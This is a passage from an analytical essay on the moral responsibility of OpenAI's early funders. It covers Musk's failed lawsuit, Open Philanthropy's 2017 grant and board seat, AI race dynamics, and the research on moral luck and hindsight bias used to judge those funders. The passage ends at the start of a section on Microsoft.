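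Musk had to sue for fraud within three years of when he discovered the facts or should have, so his claim was timely only if that happened in August 2021 or later. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years. Musk said he had understood what was happening only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, but the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). His public statement in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" counted against him. The time limit also defeated the claim against Microsoft.

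Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, there was no news of a decision. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to focus on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person would have noticed that OpenAI had changed. In June 2026, a court dismissed a separate suit in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. xAI is appealing, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

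The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached it, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped them. Musk's delay does not settle whether he was deceived, although what he knew and when is relevant to both timing and deception.

### A deceived donor can still be a contributor

Deception excuses a donor only for the money he gave because of it. Musk had made his last quarterly gift by May 2017, months before the reassurances he calls false. Nothing in Brockman's notes suggests that the founders planned to abandon the nonprofit when they took that $25 million. They may have broken a promise later, but Musk was not misinformed when he gave the money. The reassurances could have influenced only his later rent payments. He paid just under $10 million in rent after leaving the board, about a quarter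 of his total contribution, and for the last eighteen months of those payments he knew that the for-profit arm existed.

It also matters what Musk was deceived about. If a man pays for a fireworks factory because its founders promise that the workers will own it, and they sell it to shareholders instead, he has a real complaint. But he always knew that the factory would contain gunpowder. Similarly, Musk's complaint is about who owned OpenAI and who profited from it, but he knew that it was trying to build AGI before Google did.

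Musk can reply that the nonprofit structure was the safeguard, because a charity has no shareholders pressing it to hurry. On this view, a donor who relied on that structure was misled about the danger as well as the ownership. He told the jury that concern for safety was one of his reasons for making OpenAI a nonprofit. But in 2017 he had been willing to give up that structure if he was in charge. Much of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which is his opponent and chose what to publish, though Gonzalez Rogers also saw signs that he had considered converting the lab himself. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about xAI, the for-profit lab he founded in 2023, Musk agreed that the profit motive created "some safety risk" there too. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business.

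That objection may well be sound. Musk's willingness to accept a company under his own control did not mean he agreed to one controlled by others, and he may have been wronged when the other founders built theirs with his donations. But this is a question of fairness between the founders and has little bearing on his part in the race. Musk also said of OpenAI in court that "without me, it would not exist". If so, his gifts and reputation made a very large difference, and he cannot claim credit for founding the lab without taking a share of responsibility for its foreseeable effects.

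### Funding a rival to a feared leader

The strongest argument for a second lab was that it could prevent a monopoly. If AGI was coming anyway and one company was far ahead, a competitor with a public mission might stop that company from deciding everyone's future. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity, so a donor could reasonably have hoped that OpenAI would be more careful than Google.

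But a rival can check the leader only if it is close behind, and Askell and her co-authors argue that close competition leads labs to cut safety work. The same gift can therefore make it less likely that one company controls AGI and more likely that somebody builds it carelessly. Musk feared both outcomes, and whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on which danger was greater.

Musk should have expected a race, because he was calling for one. In February 2016 he urged his colleagues to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency", citing DeepMind's growing chance of success. In July 2017 Sutskever sent him a plan to have the best results in the field every year and to secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Musk could not have predicted ChatGPT or the number of labs that followed. He might also say that Google was already hurrying, so OpenAI added less to the race than it seems. Even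 then, he could have foreseen that OpenAI would add to it.

OpenAI later tried to hold back newer rivals. In October 2022 Altman told its board in an email that he wanted to release a small model soon, before the start-up Stability or someone else did, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in the lawsuit.

Musk responded to OpenAI's rise much as he had to Google's, by starting another lab, xAI, in 2023. By late 2024, OpenAI and xAI were both amassing billions of dollars, according to The Verge Today (2024). Anyone who distrusts the leading lab can use the argument that justified OpenAI, and each lab that succeeds gives the next founder a new rival to distrust. Founding xAI does not prove that Musk was careless in 2015, when nobody had tried starting a rival lab as a remedy. But by 2023 he had, by his own account,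 seen that remedy fail, so he had much less excuse for expecting it to work.

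## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, while Musk was still co-chair of OpenAI, Open Philanthropy became another of its large donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advised Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away their fortune. It was one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Unlike Musk, who had paid to create a rival to Google, Open Philanthropy funded an existing lab, mainly because it wanted a say in how the lab handled safety.

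### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasoning because the grant was large and unusually structured. It recommended $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced the same terms. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

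Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, "rather than simply from contributing funding toward OpenAI's work". It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it justified the grant by the chance to influence the lab. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few companies that employed top researchers, were advancing the field and were openly trying to build AI that would transform society. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit this description. Open Philanthropy argued that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

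OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement, so the decision to give unrestricted money was its own. A grant for safety research alone might not have come with a board seat, but it would have given OpenAI less freedom to spend the money on making its models more capable. Open Philanthropy did not discuss in its explanation whether $30 million might speed up AI development, though it did say that conveying its full thinking about the size of the grant would be too difficult.

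Open Philanthropy disclosed more about personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, a group that included these two OpenAI employees. The advisers were probably right about which labs mattered. But a funder that discloses a conflict of interest only warns readers to discount its judgement, and OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication.

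### How much OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Open Philanthropy's yearly instalment of $10 million equalled 35 percent of that, and the full $30 million grant slightly exceeded it. In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million, so a $10 million instalment equalled only 19 percent of its spending.

The first instalment came at a good time for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had said it was comfortable with its share of the budget because OpenAI had other significant sources of money, but Musk, apparently the biggest of them, made his last quarterly gift two months later. OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million. Without the first $10 million, assuming it arrived that year, the same spending would have left OpenAI with liabilities nearly $3 million greater than its assets.

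### Karnofsky's four years on the board

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber counts six directors at the end of 2017, including Karnofsky, and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019. It is unclear how long Open Philanthropy was entitled to a seat. Loeber thought the seat looked permanent, but a reader replied that the deal had covered only three years. Open Philanthropy's published terms specified a period for the money but not for the seat. If the reader is right, Karnofsky stayed on after early 2020 because the other directors were happy to have him.

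Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that she and her brother had left OpenAI in late 2020. So Karnofsky seems to have remained a director for most of a year after his wife and brother-in-law left to found a competitor. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

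Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, succeeded Karnofsky on OpenAI's board in September 2021. He had been her manager at Open Philanthropy, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a *Wall Street Journal* interview reprinted by Kanebridge News. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her. He may have suggested her, but he could not have insisted on her appointment if the agreement had expired. Toner gave up the seat after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and her departure ended the link to Open Philanthropy.

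Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end, before considering renewal. It sensibly planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading labs, and whether OpenAI's leaders still agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. For a renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to become one.

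No such review seems to have appeared. Open Philanthropy had not promised to publish one, and directors normally have to keep board business confidential. According to one secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy employee said that the board seat had led to improvements that she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot give the grant much credit for changes that nobody will describe. Open Philanthropy could have said whether it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders without revealing confidential board business.

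The few specific benefits that defenders mention are hard to trace to Karnofsky. One defender cited OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over four years, but Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years before that promise. Another reader noted that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would be a tiny part of what it would have by 2027 if growth continued.

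### What would have happened without the grant

One defender of the grant, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and discussed the grant with Karnofsky, thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without it. That is a safe claim, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and looked for investors before 2019, though the original donors might instead have given more. In either case the grant hardly sped OpenAI up, and the defender hoped it had slowed the lab down by delaying its search for investors.

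Without the grant, the original donors seem unlikely to have made up the difference, since Musk paid little of the founding pledge and OpenAI fell far short of its fundraising target in 2018. OpenAI would more plausibly have looked for investors earlier, because its founders had already concluded that donations would never be enough. The grant was worth about thirteen months of OpenAI's spending at the 2017 rate and about seven at the 2018 rate, so it could have delayed the search by roughly that long.

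It is harder to say whether the delay slowed OpenAI. If investors were ready to invest large sums in 2018, the grant held back commercial money and the pressure that comes with it. Critics of the grant suspect that investors were not ready, and that the grant kept OpenAI going until it had something to show them. One critic said that without the grant, OpenAI would realistically have had less money or worse terms, either of which might have slowed it down.

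Another critic compared research of this kind to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. On those figures, an extra $30 million raises the chance of success from 39 to 55 percent for a lab that already has $50 million, but only from 95 to 96 percent for a lab that already has $300 million. OpenAI spent about $80 million in 2017 and 2018 combined, which put it closer to the lab with $50 million.

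The defender replied that OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise the next $30 million, at whatever valuation it could get. The defender had watched this happen several times as a board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, where investors responded to a good story and small milestones. OpenAI's record gives this reply some support, since it was still raising money in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, though from donors who expected no return.

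One critic estimated that the $30 million could instead have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies AI risk, for four to ten years. Even if OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere, Open Philanthropy gave up whatever such an organisation would have achieved with the money.

### Endorsement and recruitment

The grant may have affected OpenAI more by drawing people to it than by funding it. Many effective altruists trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement, so its support suggested that someone worried about AI could work at OpenAI with a clear conscience. A contributor to *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* complains that the movement gave Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, then mostly refrained from criticising him.

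Some critics suspect that Altman courted effective altruists because he saw them as potential opponents. They offer little evidence beyond the way things turned out, and Open Philanthropy's account, in which it proposed the partnership itself, counts somewhat against this suspicion. But the grant could still have discouraged opposition without Altman planning it, because a funder whose director helps oversee a lab's safety work will find it awkward to tell the public that the lab is dangerous.

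Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to make safety research more respectable and to improve the career prospects of people who wanted to do it. It therefore cannot treat the grant's effect on recruitment as an accident, although it had safety researchers in mind and some of the people who joined OpenAI worked instead on making models more capable.

One supporter of the grant guessed that people with these motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and thought the money's effect was tiny by comparison. The supporter also doubted that the grant was why most of them had joined or stayed. Amodei and Christiano, for example, were already there. But even a small share would matter. If the grant was responsible for 2 percent of the speedup, it brought advanced AI forward by between four days and three weeks.

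This supporter still thought the grant was probably among the best Open Philanthropy had made, because it had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. In the same discussion, someone suggested that making the race 0.001 percent faster would be worthwhile if it made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A sceptic, who admitted to great uncertainty, answered that even a 0.1 percent acceleration might do more harm than that focus did good. Nobody in the discussion had measured the acceleration or the change in focus. They also disagreed about how much a safety team can achieve inside a company that is trying to build more powerful models, which matters at least as much as the numbers.

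### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI's overall record, since much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in the lab's early decisions.

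His overall verdict is unclear. According to the transcript, he said that he does not look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it ranked somewhere in the middle or, if the first "not" was a slip, that it was one of the better ones. He also said that no philanthropist can entirely avoid unintended consequences, and that the duty is to do one's homework and try to reduce the risks one can see.

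Comparing OpenAI with a worse company does more to defend OpenAI than to defend the grant. If OpenAI would have existed and grown anyway, the grant deserves neither credit for the company's good precedents nor blame for its haste. The case for the grant then has to rest on what Karnofsky did as a director, and he gave no examples. He has also disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, so he is not a disinterested judge.

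### What a board seat can do

A director can question managers, argue before a decision and vote on it. With one vote among six or eight, Karnofsky could settle a matter only when the others were almost evenly divided. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a *New York Times* report that a senior scientist and several colleagues asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left to form Anthropic. This happened late in Karnofsky's term as a director, so either he did not support them or his support was not enough.

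Directors also depend on managers for information. In Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. In an interview quoted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She is hardly neutral, since she had voted to dismiss him, but if she is even partly right, a director appointed to oversee safety could not count on being told about a release as important as ChatGPT.

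A donor's bargaining power also declines as the lab finds richer backers. In 2017 OpenAI would have had trouble replacing Open Philanthropy's $10 million. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, a hundred times as much, so a threat not to renew the grant would have meant little.

It is hard to defend a grant by arguing both that it did little to speed up the lab and that it gained the funder something valuable. The first claim holds if the lab could easily have found the money elsewhere, but then the lab had little reason to give the funder much in return. The defender of the 2017 grant said that Altman was relaxed about the board seat, and that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, with no hard feelings if it preferred not to. That makes it less likely that the money was vital. It also suggests that Altman did not expect one more director to get in his way.

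Both claims can still be true, because a director keeps his vote whether or not the lab needed the money, and a persuasive one may change minds without any threat. Suppose that a grant raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and that a director who wins the right argument lowers it by one in 10,000. The two effects cancel out if the seat gives the funder a 10 percent chance of winning an argument that would otherwise have been lost, so even a seat with little influence could justify the grant.

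But the funder can take credit only for the arguments won because of the seat. Amodei and Christiano were already inside OpenAI and could argue for safety without Karnofsky. Labs sometimes appoint cautious directors without a donor's help. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation cited his research and government experience, and said the appointment built on governance commitments it had made during reviews by two state attorneys general. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but the foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. OpenAI might not have made such an appointment in 2017, when it was small and no regulator was pressing it.

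A board seat also makes a funder responsible for more. In Lepora and Goodin's theory of complicity, someone who helps to plan a wrong is more deeply involved than someone who only funds it. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's money. If those steps made the race worse, he shares responsibility for them unless he opposed them or had good reason to think they would reduce the danger. A funder who takes a seat and makes little use of it is therefore in a worse moral position than one who only gives money.

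To justify such a grant, a funder would need to get firm promises while the lab still needs the money. It could ask for a minimum level of spending on safety, advance notice of major releases, or the right to choose its director's successor. It should also decide beforehand what would make it leave the board and criticise the lab in public, since a director who will never leave is easy to outvote and ignore. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave it a board seat and shared oversight of safety work, but none of these protections. They also made its influence depend on one man with known personal ties to OpenAI's staff. When some of those staff left to start a competitor, he could no longer stay on the board, and Open Philanthropy had no published right to replace him.

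## Judging early funders by how things turned out

Much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy's grant came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and its board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in 2023. Nobody knew in 2017 that either would happen. Critics who treat these events as proof that the early funders were careless may be blaming them for bad luck. But the future is always uncertain, so a funder cannot escape blame just by pointing to that uncertainty.

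### Moral luck

In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck. How much we blame someone seems to depend on outcomes they did not control. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, give a typical example. Sally and John both drive home drunk. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home safely. Many philosophers expect people to find Sally more blameworthy. But people also tend to believe that a person is responsible only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled where the child was. Nagel saw no satisfactory way to give up either belief.

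A common reply is that luck changes not how blameworthy Sally is but what other people know about her and what she must repair. An onlooker who cannot tell how drunk the two drivers were may reasonably guess that Sally was worse. She also owes something to the child's parents, while John owes nothing to anyone, however reckless he was. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander would feel. Levine makes a similar point about the Dresden bomber crews.

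If this reply is right, the harm that OpenAI's funders helped cause can affect how much they ought to do about it now, but it cannot make their decisions in 2015 or 2017 any worse.

### How outcomes affect judgement

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out, even when they want to judge it on its merits. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper. *Hindsight bias* describes one of his experiments, in which five groups of students read about a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Four groups were each told of a different outcome, which was a British victory, a Gurkha victory or one of two kinds of stalemate. The fifth group was told nothing about the result. All the students then estimated the chances of each outcome as if they did not know what had happened. Students gave a higher probability to the outcome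 they had been told about, even when it was false.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But many other experiments have found hindsight bias, so the case for it does not depend on his work.

Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision worse because it ended badly, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.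 Across all the matched cases, they rated the successful decision higher 44 percent of the time and the failed one higher 9 percent of the time.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, perhaps partly because each participant saw only one outcome. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

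Outcomes seem to increase blame mainly by changing what people think someone should have foreseen. In an experiment by Kneer and Machery, 566 people read about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filled bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Each read one of two endings. Those who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those who read that he was fine. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have expected an accident, though they did not think she had known more. On reflection, most people seem to accept that luck does not change blame. When another 95 people read both endings side by side, 87 percent blamed the two mothers equally, though only 64 percent thought they deserved equal punishment.

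In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) describe ten experiments with 2,043 people in which they looked for ways to correct the distortion. In one story, a farmer skips flood protection for her workers' houses and spends the money on their kitchens. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped only a little. Asking them to consider the other possible ending helped more. Having an expert witness tell them that the chance of a flood had been 5 percent helped most. People then judged the farmer about equally negligent whether or not a flood came, although they still blamed her slightly more if it did.

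An outcome can be useful evidence when someone judging a decision knows less than the person who made it. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space shuttle accident, after which it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that bad outcomes make people seem more negligent, and they discuss whether this is a bias or a sensible change of mind.

Outsiders know much less than Open Philanthropy did about its talks with OpenAI and about Karnofsky's work on the board. OpenAI's later conduct therefore gives them some reason to suspect that Open Philanthropy misjudged OpenAI's leaders. But this evidence is weak, because after 2017 those leaders faced rivals and sums of money that might have changed anyone's behaviour.

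### What critics said between 2015 and 2017

No expert can say how likely an AI race was as of 2017. The best substitute for that estimate is what informed people wrote before they knew how things would turn out.

Most early critics objected to OpenAI's promise to share its research. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) within days of OpenAI's launch. He imagines a Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as necessary, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests. Alexander thought this would be especially dangerous if AI went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond a human's in about a month, because nobody would have time to arrange for many AIs to keep one another in check, as OpenAI hoped they would. *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is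 Trying to Solve?* (2015) compares open AI research to making it easy for everyone to build a nuclear bomb.

Both of OpenAI's main safety-motivated funders, Musk and Open Philanthropy, knew about this objection. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk Alexander's essay and warned him that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", according to emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Open Philanthropy listed the essay among the sources for its grant. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but no longer saw a clear disagreement after OpenAI's newer statements.

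Informed people also disagreed about whether openness was a mistake. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander by defending open-source AI and opposing large secret projects. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that AI safety researchers were divided. Krakovna also thought people had good reason to fear a concentration of power.

The warning about openness is weak evidence that the funders were careless, because it was about a different harm from the one critics now complain about. OpenAI later kept its most capable models proprietary, and critics mostly accuse it of haste and commercial ambition.

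Other doubts were too general to tell a donor what to look for. In *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin points out that removing a financial incentive does not necessarily stop things from going wrong, which is true of every nonprofit.

Alexander came closer to describing the later harm at the end of his essay. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying and that careful researchers might be unable to keep up without cutting corners. But he said founding OpenAI seemed like "an act of desperation", and he saw the race as a possible reason for it rather than a consequence.

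In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI, as a credible rival, had removed the comfortable lead that would have let DeepMind check its work. He thought each lab would trust itself more than the other, so each might release a system that was only probably safe to stop the other from releasing a worse one. Hoffman also criticised Open Philanthropy for giving OpenAI more than it had recently given four AI safety organisations combined, and for spending so much of Karnofsky's time on the lab.

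Hoffman warned specifically of a harm that critics now blame on OpenAI, but his warning is limited evidence against the funders. He published it shortly after Open Philanthropy had announced the grant, so it could influence only what Karnofsky did on the board and whether Open Philanthropy renewed its support. He also thought his argument applied only if the two labs' research was relevant to superintelligence, and he thought the research probably was not.

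Readers disputed the warning at once. One replied that a race was already under way and that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start it, especially in Asia. Another pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI research groups before OpenAI existed, so describing a contest between two labs made little sense. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind's importance. When he reposted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, someone from a machine-learning start-up replied that existing models were nowhere near improving themselves without supervision.

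These replies cast doubt on how much OpenAI would add to the race but do not show that it would add nothing. By April 2017, a funder could have known that a second lab might make the first one hurry, and that informed people disagreed about how much this mattered. Neither Alexander nor Hoffman predicted that a nonprofit board would be unable to fire its chief executive.

### The 2024 dispute

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Stephen Fowler argued that OpenAI was clearly putting progress ahead of safety, and that this had always been the most likely result because people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in decisions about AI safety again, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano in particular. He acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy.

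One critic asked whether Fowler meant that the grant was so obviously bad in advance that it should discredit everyone who made it, and Fowler said yes. The critic agreed that such an argument could work in principle but thought Fowler had not come close to proving it. Fowler had cited the board's failure to remove Altman permanently as a sign that the grant bought little influence. But when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay out. If he had, Fowler would probably not have called the grant's influence disappointing, even though Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision would have been the same. Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy was close to OpenAI and should have known more than people betting online.

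Someone else suggested that predictions from the time would be better evidence, because if the bad result was the most likely one, people should have been saying so. One opponent of working inside the labs claimed to have been saying so since 2018, a year after the grant. Hoffman had warned earlier, but about competition rather than greed.

However, Fowler does not need a witness if a careful funder could have worked out the danger alone. Another participant objected that OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, and Fowler reasonably replied that nonprofits can pursue wealth and power too. OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that donations would not be enough, and Open Philanthropy could have asked them about this. Their answer would have shown that OpenAI might soon depend on investors, though not that it was bound to neglect safety.

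The participants also argued about how to investigate a mistake of this kind. One recommended a blameless review, which hospitals and airlines use after accidents and Google's engineers use after outages. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for faults in the system instead of culprits. People who do not fear punishment are more willing to explain what went wrong. This participant argued that demanding repercussions before any investigation would make scapegoats of the people whose help investigators would need.

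Others doubted that the practice suited a large funder. The head of a company can order a review, question the staff and change how they work, but nobody has that authority over Open Philanthropy. Many people who work on AI safety also depend on its money, which gives them a reason not to criticize it openly. If a review doesn't name who made a mistake, donors and grantees learn less about whose judgement to trust.

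A blameless review also assumes that people acted reasonably given what they knew, which is what the two sides of a moral dispute disagree about. Open Philanthropy could avoid this problem by letting outside reviewers establish what it knew and when, with a promise that nobody would lose a job over an honest mistake. Readers could then judge its conduct, but only if the reviewers could publish what they found.

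One participant proposed judging leaders by how they treat people who disagree with them. A leader who admits a decision is close and answers objections deserves more leniency than one who dismisses them. By this standard, Open Philanthropy did fairly well on openness, since it cited a prominent critic and described its own earlier disagreement with OpenAI. It did less well on the race, which it did not discuss in its explanation of the grant.

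### Whether a deliberate gambler can plead bad luck

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was generally willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". A funder with this policy expects most of its bets to fail, and some participants in the 2024 dispute worried that punishing failure would discourage them. Doing nothing is also a risk, but few people notice the good a funder failed to do, so leaders who fear for their jobs will prefer safe grants that achieve little.

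This is a good defence against the charge of wasting money. It is much weaker against the charge of causing harm, as one of the same participants recognised. If a $30 million grant achieves nothing, the funder has lost its money and the chance to help someone else, but a grant that speeds up a dangerous race exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

Suppose a foundation makes 20 bold grants to AI labs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of making the race worse. A bad result from any particular grant is unlucky, but the chance of at least one is 88 percent, so the foundation cannot call it bad luck when one occurs. It has to show that the benefits it expected from the whole policy justified the risk to other people, and that it took reasonable steps to reduce that risk.

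Bernard Williams imagined a painter, based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. The painter cannot know that he will become great, and Williams thought that only success could justify his choice. Funders who expect a good future to vindicate a risky grant rely on the same idea. But they are in a better position than the painter, because they can estimate the odds beforehand, ask critics to check them, and refuse to pay if the risk to others is too high.

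The same standard must apply when things go well. If OpenAI builds advanced AI safely, Open Philanthropy will deserve credit only for benefits it had good reason to expect. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, made a very profitable investment in Anthropic, but the profit is not evidence that its managers were careful. Karnofsky's argument that OpenAI set good precedents is also partly an argument from outcomes. Critics who reject it for that reason cannot consistently condemn him because of ChatGPT. In practice, people rarely apply the standard evenly. Baron and Hershey note that governments do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well, so a reckless funder who gets lucky may keep a good reputation and take similar risks again.

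### What a careful funder could have known

To judge a funder fairly, a critic should consider what the funder knew when it made the decision, or could have learned with reasonable effort. More effort is reasonable when more is at stake. The critic should name a specific way the money could cause harm and estimate how likely that harm looked then, preferably from what people wrote at the time. The critic should then say what a reasonable funder would have done about a risk of that size, which may mean asking for better terms rather than refusing to fund the lab. It also helps to check whether the criticism would still seem fair if the lab had turned out well.

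A funder's knowledge grows after it pays, so the test gives different answers for different dates. For Open Philanthropy, the main ones are these:

| Date | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build transformative AI; OpenAI might soon need far more than donors would give | Estimate the effect on competition; ask who would pay for the computers |
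| April 2017 | Hoffman had explained how a close rival could make DeepMind less careful | Answer him, and press OpenAI to plan for avoiding a race |
| Late 2017 | OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, which a director could have asked about | Seek safeguards that would bind future investors |
| 2019 | OpenAI had a for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft | Reconsider the partnership and say publicly whether it still trusted OpenAI |

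On this test, Open Philanthropy was not negligent for failing to foresee ChatGPT or the events of November 2023. But it should have considered whether helping a second lab would make the first move faster. Doing so required no technical expertise, and Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that mattered most. If it considered the question privately and had good grounds for thinking the effect small, it may have acted reasonably even if it was wrong. If it never considered the question, it was careless, and would have been just as careless if OpenAI had turned out well.

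Funders could make such judgements easier by writing down, before they pay, how likely they think each serious harm is. Open Philanthropy published no figure for the harm it might do or the benefit it hoped to achieve. A dated estimate would have given its critics a probability made before the outcome was known, like the expert's 5 percent in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story. Critics could also have checked whether the estimate was reasonable when Open Philanthropy made it.

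## Microsoft and the pressure to launch

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was more than thirty times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. Donors had hoped to influence OpenAI through its board, but Microsoft wanted products it could sell. In February 2023 it put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, reportedly after OpenAI had urged it to go more slowly. Microsoft thus joined the race itself. It may also have put some pressure on OpenAI to hurry, which is the usual worry about commercial investors in a careful lab.

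### What Microsoft paid for

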